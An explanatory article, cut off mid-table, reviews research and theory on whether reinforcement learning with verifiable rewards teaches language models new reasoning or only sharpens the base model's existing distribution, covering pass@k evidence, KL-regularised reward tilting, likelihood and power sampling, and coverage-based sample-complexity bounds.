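# Theories of reinforcement learning as distribution sharpening in language models

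## What does it mean to say that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it make attempts and rewarding the ones that succeed. Developers of large language models use it after the model has learned to predict text, often to make it better at mathematics and programming. Afterwards the model gets far more questions right at the first attempt. Researchers disagree about where that gain comes from. The model may have learned new ways of solving problems, or it may already have been able to produce the good solutions, but only rarely, and RL made them more frequent. People call the second possibility distribution sharpening, or just sharpening.

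### Responses, rewards and scores

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a finished response gives the probability of the whole response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

where x is the prompt and y the response. For any one question, then, a model amounts to a very long list of possible responses with a probability next to each, and running the model draws one entry from the list. Sharpening theories describe how training changes those probabilities. The "base model" in these theories is the model as it stands before the RL under study. It may already have had other fine-tuning.

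In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. The model samples a group of responses to each question, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that scored well and lowers the probability of the others. A popular algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, subtracting the average leaves zero for each of them, so the model learns nothing from that group.

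Many training set-ups also penalise the model for moving away from the base model. This KL penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y sampled from the trained model π, where π₀ is the base model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model favours responses that are unlikely under the base model. A larger β pulls the trained model more strongly towards the base model.

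The argument relies on two scores, pass@k and maj@k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, averaged over questions. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a question that the model gets right one time in a hundred has a pass@256 of about 92%. (In practice, researchers draw n samples and compute the share of all k-sized subsets that contain a correct one, which is less noisy than drawing k samples once.) Maj@k is stricter. It is the share of questions on which the most common answer among k samples is correct, so the correct answer has to appear more often than each wrong one.

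### Better at one try, no better at many

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, was an early report of the pattern. RL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. When the team sampled many responses per question, they found that RL raised Maj@k but not pass@k. They concluded that RL seemed to promote correct responses already among the model's top candidates, rather than improve its "fundamental capabilities". A learned reward model scored the responses, so the run was not quite RLVR, and it started from an instruction-tuned model.

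Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. They used six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH500 and the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and drew up to 128 or 1,024 samples per question. The RL-trained models scored higher with one sample per question (k = 1), but the base models had overtaken them by the time k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which has many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

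Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 questions from the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH, without a KL penalty. Their GRPO run had the following scores, in per cent.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
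| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 comes in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 has hardly changed. Pass@256 falls later, while pass@1 rises slowly. Five other RL algorithms scored between 67.0 and 69.7 on the test set's pass@256, so for several of them the score was flat. The finding that RL does not raise pass@k at large k is therefore more robust than the finding that RL lowers it, which depends more on the run and its length.

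To see how the two curves can cross, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and RL raises one chance to 90% and drops the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME questions at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On part of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the RL-trained model solved 20 problems, 19 of which its starting model had also solved. Yue and colleagues also reported that the base model assigns quite high probability to the RL-trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two questions. They concluded that RLVR's reasoning stays within what the base model can already do.

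### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that tries 1,024 times may get it right by luck or through a faulty argument. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) base their objection on this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. In one of their examples, a question about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, Qwen2.5-32B assumed without reason that the rhombus was a square and put the crossing point of the diagonals in the wrong place. It still arrived at the correct answer, 480, so pass@k counts the problem as solved.

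Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer, are correct. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they had another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judge each one three times, and they checked some doubtful cases themselves. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version that Yue and colleagues had also tested. On plain pass@k they saw the same crossing. On CoT-Pass@K the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger for the 2025 exam, whose questions appeared after the base model's training data ends.

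The effect did not extend to every benchmark. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model could solve the problems properly given enough tries, so RL made less difference, and on Minerva the RL-trained model showed no improvement. There was also no clear gap in CoT-Pass@K at large K in mathematics when RL started from a model already trained on a stronger model's solutions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made bolder claims in an earlier version of the paper, calling pass@k itself a flawed measure and reporting gains "for all values of K". In the published version, they say that seeing the wider reach requires suitable benchmarks and a good training recipe.

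Yue and colleagues had anticipated the worry about guessing, and had made several checks:

- They ran coding tasks, where a lucky guess will almost never pass all the tests, and found the same crossing.
- They read by hand the correct-answer solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions that the models could solve, those with accuracy below 5%. For 24 of the base model's 25 such questions at least one solution was sound. For the RL-trained model it was 23 of 25.
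- They removed AIME questions that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and the curves kept their shape. On the hardest of these the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6 questions (after they set aside one unclear case) and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6.

Reading the models' answers by hand gives good evidence that base models do find real solutions to hard questions. But it covers few AIME questions, and it cannot show how the 32-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues studied got its answers. Their evidence depends on a judge that can make mistakes.

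Coding should settle the question because guessing hardly helps there, but the results conflict. Wen and colleagues tested two other RL-trained coding models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, and found higher pass@k than in the model both started from, up to k = 1,024. For Skywork-OR1, the difference at large k came only from the medium and hard problems. Guessing probably explains part of the base models' lead on the AIME, but it cannot explain why a base model overtakes its RL-trained version in code as k grows. Some RL runs widen the set of problems a model can solve, but many of the open ones do not, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) still treats the loss at large k as a real effect that needs explaining.

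### The reward tilt

RL with a KL penalty has an exact best solution, and most of the theory starts from it. Fix one question and write r(y) for the reward of response y. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by whatever constant Z makes the total 1:

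π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Solving this for log π₀(y) and substituting it into J makes the reward terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. This kind of reweighting is usually called a tilt, and this one is the reward tilt.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/β), leaves that of every wrong one unchanged, and then divides everything by Z. If the base model is right with probability p, then Z = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β) (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). The odds of a correct response therefore go up by a factor of exp(1/β). Correct responses keep their proportions to one another, and so do wrong ones. A response with probability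 zero stays at zero, and *The Invisible Leash* (2025) starts from this fact.

Suppose a question has five possible responses, A to E, and only A and B are correct. If exp(1/β) is 9, then β is about 0.46 and Z is 0.88 + 9 × 0.12 = 1.96. The last column shows the result of a different operation, squaring the base probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1.

| Response | Base model | Reward tilt | Squared and rescaled |
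|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.10 | 0.459 | 0.028 |
| B (correct) | 0.02 | 0.092 | 0.001 |
| C (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.701 |
| D (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.153 | 0.252 |
| E (wrong) | 0.08 | 0.041 | 0.018 |
| Correct in total | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

The tilt raises the chance of a correct response from 0.12 to 0.55, and A remains five times as likely as B. The tilt also reproduces what DeepSeek observed. Suppose A and B end in the same answer while C, D and E each end in a different one. With 64 samples, the base model already finds the correct answer almost every time, so pass@64 can barely rise. But the tilt changes the result of majority voting, which is nearly always C before the tilt and the correct answer after it.

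Real training departs from this picture in at least two ways. First, some RLVR methods drop the KL penalty, and then the formula no longer gives a single optimum, because any distribution that puts all its probability on correct responses earns the full reward. Second, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response to a given question by the same factor, however the model reached the answer, so the share of correct answers that rest on sound reasoning should not change. Wen and colleagues found that this share rose on the training questions of a DAPO run. They suggest why RL can favour sound reasoning even though the checker does not assess the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, it earns more than the group's average reward, and GRPO makes it more likely. This explains why sound reasoning becomes more common overall,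 but does not by itself explain why its share among correct answers rises. That requires something beyond the exact tilt, such as habits that carry over from one question to another.

### The other thing called sharpening

The last column of the table needs no checker. It comes from rewarding the model for saying what it already finds probable. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening by such a self-reward, a score computed from the base model alone, and their main case is the log-probability log π₀(y). Putting that in place of r(y) in the formula for the tilt gives

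π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(log π₀(y)/β) = π₀(y)^(1 + 1/β),

which at β = 1 is the square of the base distribution. As β shrinks, all the probability moves to the single most likely response. This is likelihood sharpening. It has the same algebra as the reward tilt and a different source of information, and in the example it does damage: the correct total falls to 0.03 and the wrong response C climbs to 0.70. If C had been the correct response, the same squaring would have raised the success rate from 0.50 to 0.70.

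Likelihood sharpening works on whole responses, whereas sampling at low temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives a small example in which one opening token leads to a single continuation with weight 0.40, and another leads to two continuations with weight 0.25 each. Squaring the weights of whole responses favours the first opening, by 0.16 to 0.125. Squaring the token weights favours the second, by 0.25 to 0.16, because the second token's weight is the sum of its two continuations' weights, 0.50.

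Writers often don't distinguish between the two meanings. Karan and Du suggest that RL-trained models may be sharper versions of their base models, then sample from a likelihood-sharpened base model to get a similar effect. They report results close to GRPO's on MATH500 and better ones on some tasks outside mathematics. Matrenok and colleagues use "sharpening" in a third sense, to mean the observed effect that accuracy improves while the range of solved problems narrows.

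*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with rewarding correct answers by training the same models on each separately. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500 from 58.3% to 66.9%. Sharpening the model by rewarding log-probability raised accuracy to 63.5% at the best checkpoint, but accuracy then fell to 19.6% by the end of training, even though log-probability kept improving. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the most probable responses tend to be short, and the model drifted toward them. Fixing the response length prevented most of the collapse, and the model finished at 60.0%.

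## When can a model improve by trusting its own probabilities?

Several groups have reported that models improved by training on their own output without anyone checking the answers, even though such training adds no new information. Huang and colleagues explain these gains in terms of computation. A model's weights determine the probability of every possible response, and therefore which response is most likely, but finding that response may require an enormous search. Training can do this search once and store the result in the weights.

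### Easy to score, hard to find

Scoring a response takes little compute, because one pass through the model gives the probability of every token in it. Finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, can miss that response, as it would in Karan and Du's example of the two opening tokens.

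Self-training gets around this by sampling many responses, keeping the most likely ones and training the model to produce them directly. The model then does better at its task only if likely responses are also good ones. The theory assumes they are, and Huang and colleagues have some evidence for this. In four pairings of model and task, correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, though less clearly on ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic questions.

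Write y*(x) for the base model's likeliest response to prompt x. A trained model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

Pr[ π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the outer probability is over prompts. A (0.1, 0.4)-sharpened model, for example, gives the base model's likeliest response at least 60% of the time on at least 90% of prompts. Any δ below 0.5 is good enough in practice. Once a single response has more than half the probability, each of its tokens must have more than half at its own step, so greedy decoding is certain to find it. Correctness appears nowhere in the definition.

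### The price of poor coverage

In this theory the learner cannot look inside the base model. It can draw n prompts, sample N responses to each, and read off the probability of each response. Its cost is the total number of samples, n · N. How large that has to be depends on the coverage coefficient

C = average over prompts of 1/π₀(y*(x) | x).

Despite the name, a higher coefficient means poorer coverage. If the likeliest response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it takes 1,000 samples on average to see it once.

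Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows with C. For any C and ε they construct a family of possible base models, each with a coverage coefficient of at most about C. A learner that has to succeed on every model in the family, in the sense of giving y*(x) more than half the probability on a share 1 − ε of prompts, needs at least on the order of

C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

samples, where |Π| is the number of models in the family. This is a worst-case result, so a particular model may be easier to sharpen.

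Their simplest algorithm nearly matches the bound. It samples N responses to each prompt, keeps the most likely one, and fine-tunes the model on the responses it kept. This requires N to be around C/ε. If the most likely response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on every prompt and ε is 0.1, then C is 1,000 and the method needs on the order of 10,000 samples per prompt, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

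That is more than needed when every prompt is equally hard, since about 2,300 samples would find a 1-in-1,000 response with 90% probability. The extra samples allow for cases where some prompts are harder than others. C would also be about 1,000 if the model were almost certain on nine-tenths of the prompts and its likeliest response had a probability of 1 in 10,000 on the rest, and a learner that uses the same N for every prompt has to draw enough samples for the hard ones. An adaptive version avoids some of this waste by stopping on each prompt once it has drawn enough responses that any likelier than the best so far would probably have appeared. This changes the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

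Coverage of a single exact response can be very poor when responses are long. If the most likely response has 200 tokens and each token has a probability of 0.95, the whole response appears about once in 28,500 samples. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their results in which any response close enough to the most likely one counts. They cite studies suggesting that coverage is good in practice, but those studies measure how often models produce any desirable response, which is an easier condition to meet.

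### Fine-tuning or RL

The other algorithm is RL with log π₀(y) as the reward and a KL penalty, whose exact optimum is the base distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β. The version that Huang and colleagues analyse first uses only two sampled responses per prompt, y and y′. It adjusts the model π to make the two sides of this equation as close as possible:

β · [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(y′)/π₀(y′))] = log π₀(y) − log π₀(y′).

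The optimum satisfies the equation exactly, because the normalising constant cancels when one response is subtracted from the other.

Both algorithms assume realizability, meaning that the model being trained can represent its target distribution. For fine-tuning, the target is the distribution of the most likely of N samples, and for RL it is the tilted distribution. A real network may not be able to represent either one.

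RL also requires the most likely response to be at least 1 + γ times as probable as any other, where γ is the margin. Two responses with almost the same probability earn almost the same reward, so RL has to optimise very precisely to separate them. With γ = 0.1, making the most likely response 1,000 times as probable as a runner-up requires a β of about 0.014. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it keeps the more likely of two sampled responses, however small the gap. The guarantee for this RL method also requires good coverage for every model in the class, which is a stronger condition than a small C.

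The advantage of RL is that it can explore. Both methods so far rely on the base model to produce the likeliest response by itself. Huang and colleagues also study an RL algorithm, XPO, with a bonus that steers it towards responses about which it has little information. Suppose the probability of a response is proportional to exp(φ(x, y) · θ), where φ is a known list of d features and θ is a list of d unknown weights. Each probability that the learner reads gives it information about θ, and therefore about responses it has never sampled. The number of samples needed then grows only polynomially with d and does not depend on C, which can be exponential in d for such models.

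Avoiding the lower bound in this way depends on the structure of the model class and on the learner's access to the probabilities of responses that the base model did not produce. The example is also artificial, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because anyone who knew θ could sharpen the model by multiplying θ by a constant. Whether a large language model has enough structure of this kind is an open question.

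### Trying it with 50 samples

Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt in their experiments. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 50 samples. The experiments therefore test whether higher-probability responses are better, but provide little evidence about the sample counts in the theorems.

Picking the most likely of the 50 sampled responses, without any training, beat ordinary sampling for every model and task. Results were mixed against greedy decoding, though every model improved on at least one task. Accuracy usually levelled off after 10 or 20 samples and sometimes fell as N grew. Likelihood was a poor predictor of quality for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K, the most likely responses were short and left out the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by response length, or taking a majority vote,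 generally gave larger gains.

They then fine-tuned Phi3.5-Mini on the responses they had picked. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, accuracy rose by 19.2% on MATH and 12.5% on ProntoQA. It rose by only 1.8% on GSM8K, where log-probability tracked accuracy less well. These are relative gains, so 19.2% would take a model from 40% to about 48%. They are averages over three runs, using the best checkpoint from each. Mistral-7B gained 8.9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of 5.6 either way.

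### Does likelihood account for RLVR's gains?

This theory has no verifier. RLVR does, so the theorems apply to RLVR only if rewarding correct answers favours much the same responses as rewarding likely ones. One way to test this further hypothesis is to sharpen a base model without a verifier and measure how much of RL's improvement appears.

Karan and Du tried this with power sampling, which aims at the distribution π₀(y)^α. They found α = 4 best, which corresponds to β = 1/3. Drawing from this distribution directly would require a sum over all possible responses, so they use a standard approximation, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. The sampler picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

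min{1, [π₀(new)/π₀(old)]^α · q(old | new)/q(new | old)},

where q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new version given the old one. After ten rounds of this the model moves on to the next block. The whole procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after GRPO. Using only the model's own likelihoods, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from RL. However, plain low-temperature sampling scored 69.0%, which recovers two-thirds of that gain. Power sampling closed 61% of the remaining gap between low-temperature sampling and GRPO.

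A later test was much less favourable to power sampling. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with versions they had trained with GRPO. They measured gains from a baseline of sampling at temperature 0.6, which already sharpens the base models somewhat. Power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of RL's gain on MATH500. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams it gave no consistent gain, and more of its responses ended without an answer.

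Power sampling might fail on hard problems because the power distribution is a bad target, or because the sampler does not reach it. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that the samplers fall well short of the target. At α = 4, the Metropolis–Hastings version behaves like hill climbing. It accepts almost any rewrite that raises the likelihood, then gets stuck. The paper also examined *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster method that extends many partial responses in parallel and duplicates the promising ones. It started with 64 partial responses, but those left at the end descended from only six of them. A cruder procedure, which keeps the four most likely of 16 partial responses every 64 tokens, did about as well, scoring 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B against 70.6% for Power-SMC.

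Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this worked better than any sampler, scoring 78.4% on MATH500 compared with 75.4% for low-temperature sampling. For Phi-3.5-mini, it worked worse than Power-SMC. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into very short responses, and they reported no score for it.

### Why short answers win

Mittal and colleagues saw this collapse in all three models they trained on likelihood. The table compares these results with those from training on task reward in the same RL framework. It shows accuracy in per cent at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

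| Model and test | Base | Likelihood, best | Likelihood, end | Task reward, best | Task reward, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 58.3 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 43.4 | 40.9 |

In the Qwen3 run the likelihood reward rose throughout, so the optimiser was doing its job and the objective was at fault.

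The bias towards short responses can be very large. A 20-token answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.8 has a total probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, while a 300-token solution with a mean of 0.97 has a total probability of 0.97³⁰⁰, or about 0.0001. The short answer is over 100 times as likely, even though the model is more confident on average in each token of the long solution. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the short answer over 100 million times as likely. With the response length fixed, Llama finished at 44.5% instead of 1.9%.

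This also suggests why weak search can do better than strong search. Picking from 50 samples, or making ten rewrites per block, moves a model towards more likely responses without reaching the short, empty ones. Karan and Du's power samples averaged 679 tokens, slightly longer than the base model's 600.

Mild sharpening can be stable even in training. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B towards π₀(y)^1.25 with no task reward, and at the end of the run it scored 35.2% on AIME 2024, a gain half as large as the one from task reward. Its score on the HMMT 2025 competition rose from 9.4% to 15.3%, close to the 16.6% achieved with task reward, but it hardly improved on AIME 2025. Some of the gain may come from shorter responses fitting within the token limit. Even so, likelihood sharpening is hard to dismiss as a partial explanation of the gains from task reward.

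Their comparison with power sampling is less reliable. With an exponent of 1, power sampling should reproduce the base model, but it scored 47.7% on MATH500, compared with 58.3% for the base model. Their version of the sampler seems to lose accuracy for some reason other than the exponent.

### Where RL departs from the base model's preferences

Zhang and colleagues also examined which token choices produce RL's gain. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and wherever its most likely next token differed from the RL-trained model's, they replaced it with the RL-trained model's choice. Replacing about 4% of tokens raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL-trained model's 19.3%.

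The first inserted word was always "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word was enough to reach 13.2% accuracy. Keeping this opening and using the base model's most likely token at the later points of disagreement raised accuracy to only 14.7%. So choosing the base model's most likely token gives a small part of the benefit, and most of it comes from choosing a different token. This is evidence against likelihood sharpening as the main explanation, but it is compatible with the reward tilt, which can make a token the most likely one if correct solutions tend to follow it.

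Majority voting gives another reason to distinguish the two. RL raised Maj@k in DeepSeek's early experiments, but *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reports that power sharpening can raise the total probability of correct responses while narrowing the correct answer's lead. Suppose two responses with probabilities 0.25 and 0.15 give the right answer, one with probability 0.30 gives a wrong answer, and six with probability 0.05 each give six other wrong answers. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the right answer's total from 0.40 to 0.45, but it raises the main wrong answer's from 0.30 to 0.47, so that wrong answer now wins the vote.

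On a single question, then, likelihood can only amplify preferences the model already has. Training on many questions at once is less predictable. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell with every self-reward it tested, and that the early gains depended on the model being confident when it was correct. But training that reinforced a mistake on one question could correct the model's answer to another.

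*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a larger effect of this kind. Its method, which uses the model's own consensus answers and no labels, raised pass@32 on AIME 2025 by 16.7 points, or five questions out of 30. The paper argues that concentrating on existing answers could not systematically solve questions on which every sample had been wrong. But a model that gets a question right 1% of the time will fail all 32 attempts about 72% of the time, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved questions on rare occasions.

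## Can reinforcement learning reach answers the base model almost never gives?

The reward tilt multiplies the base model's probabilities, so a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In the first version of *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) give a theorem that the same is true of any model RLVR produces by training on its own samples, because the model learns only from responses it samples and never samples one with probability zero. A corollary is that, as k grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k on a question cannot end up above the base model's.

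The paper itself points out the difficulty. A language model computes next-token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, so every token gets more than zero. Every finite response therefore has some probability under the base model, and the theorem excludes nothing. (Some sampling settings do cut off unlikely tokens entirely, but that is a choice about how to run the model.)

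The first version therefore added a bound for responses whose base probability is below a small threshold τ. Without its term for deliberate exploration, the bound caps the trained model's probability for such a response at

exp(1/β) · (τ + √(2δ)),

where δ is a budget for the KL divergence. With 1/β = 1, τ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the cap is 2.718 × (0.0001 + 0.1414), or about 0.38. A response that the base model gives once in 10,000 tries could become one that the trained model gives on more than a third of tries, and the bound would still hold. Almost all of the 0.38 comes from √(2δ), which has nothing to do with how rare the response was.

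A direct calculation gives a tighter limit, which depends on how far the developer lets the trained model diverge from the base model. If the KL divergence is at most 0.01, a response with a probability of 0.0001 under the base model can rise to only about 0.004. A divergence of 2.8 is enough to raise it to 0.38, and over a 1,000-token response that divergence averages less than 0.003 per token.

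By October 2026 a revised version had replaced these theorems with measurements and changed the subtitle from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin". The revision measures empirical support, the set of questions on which a model gives at least one verified correct response in n samples. A model may still be able to answer a question outside this set, since zero successes in 8,192 samples shows, with 95% confidence, only that its chance of a correct response is below about 1 in 2,700. The revision also notes that reward reweighting can make solutions from the base model's tail likely enough to find in practice.

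### Many small changes

Suppose a correct solution depends on 100 token choices, and the base model makes each of them correctly with probability 0.90. The full sequence then has a probability of about 0.00003, or once in 38,000 tries. If RL raises each probability to 0.99, the full sequence has a probability of about 0.37, so it appears in more than a third of tries. The support has not changed, and the correct token was already the base model's most likely choice at every step.

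Measurements on real models are fairly consistent with this account. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions on text those versions had written for AIME 2024. The next-token distributions were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and at more than 98% for the one trained with GRPO under tighter constraints. Where the distributions differed, RL had mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates and had rarely introduced new ones.

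These few positions strongly affect accuracy. When the team inserted a small number of the base model's token choices into the RL-trained model's solutions, accuracy fell back to the base model's level. In a 5,000-token solution, 2% of positions is 100 tokens, as many as in the example above. So the finding that RL reorders familiar tokens is good evidence about how RL works, but it doesn't imply a low limit on what the model can achieve, because a new proof can consist entirely of familiar next steps.

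### Waiting for the first success

The number of responses sampled during training is a more serious limit than the base model's support. RLVR cannot reward a correct response until the model samples one. If the probability of a correct response is one in a million and the model attempts the question 16 times per training step, the first success takes about 62,500 steps on average. Until then every response is wrong, and GRPO gets no training signal from the question. A run of 450 steps, the length of Yue and colleagues' run, would have less than a 1% chance of producing the correct response even once.

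This calculation assumes that the probability stays the same during the wait. It need not, because training on easier questions may raise it. Better exploration might also help, and Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how much. They count two costs separately: how many responses the learner has to check for reward, and how many it has to sample from a model. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the probability a response has at the optimum of KL-penalised RL and its probability under the base model. (Huang and colleagues used an average over prompts instead.)

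The exploration algorithm XPO can keep the number of checks low even when coverage is poor. Sampling is different. Foster and colleagues prove that, with enough features describing each response, any algorithm in their framework must either check at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples on the order of

min{C, exp(1/(2β))},

where C is the coverage coefficient and the maximum reward is 1.

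In the proof, only one response earns a reward, and the learner doesn't know which. It can search for model parameters that make this response likely, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or it can sample from the base model until the response appears. Clever exploration reduces how many responses need checking, but the learner still has to find the rewarding one in one of these two ways. The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the base model and requests rewards only for those that would be informative. This helps when a person has to check the responses. In RLVR a program checks them with little compute, so sampling is more likely to be the bottleneck.

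The proof uses only one prompt, so the learner has no easier prompts to learn from. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, allow many prompts and still find what they call a base model barrier. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, N tokens long, with k possible tokens at each position. They also assume that training changes only the model's last layer, and that some setting of that layer's weights scores every correct next token above the alternatives by a margin γ.

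The result depends on the base model's likelihood quantile, Q(ε). To find it, rank the prompts by the probability that the base model gives to the correct response, and read off the value a fraction ε of the way up from the bottom. If Q(0.05) is 0.001, the base model gives the correct response at least one time in a thousand on about 95% of prompts. Reducing the average error to ε with a reward only for the finished response takes on the order of

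(1/Q(ε) + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. A lower bound shows that no learner can do much better in the worst case. If the base model is no better than random guessing on more than a share ε of prompts, then 1/Q(ε) is kᴺ, which grows exponentially with the length of the response.

More supervised training before RL does not remove the barrier in general. In the worst case, Q(ε) stays at the level of random guessing when there are too few labelled examples to reach error ε, and enough examples to raise Q(ε) would also reduce the error to about ε without any RL. RL remains efficient on prompts where the base model already has a reasonable chance of answering correctly.

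Learning takes far fewer attempts when each step is rewarded. If a verifier can check after every token whether the response is right so far, the learner can find the first token by trial and error, keep it, and move on to the second. The kᴺ term then shrinks to roughly N · k, which for ten possible tokens and 20 positions is a drop from 10²⁰ to about 200. In a simulation with 128-token responses, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² for four of 32 types of prompt. Rewarding only finished responses left these four at zero through 4,000 training steps, while step-by-step rewards improved them.

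It is unclear how much of this carries over to real models. A mathematics question usually has many acceptable solutions, and their combined probability can be far higher than that of any single one. A real network also changes its internal features during training, so what it learns on easy questions may help more than the frozen-feature model allows. However, a checker that reliably judges every partial solution is hard to build, and in this theory it provides nearly as much information as the solution itself.

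### Counting gains and losses

Wu and colleagues compared trained models with their base models on each question. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 on most other tasks, which covered science, coding, logic and factual questions. The table shows five of their comparisons.

| RL-trained model | Both solved | Gained by RL | Lost by RL | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
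| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

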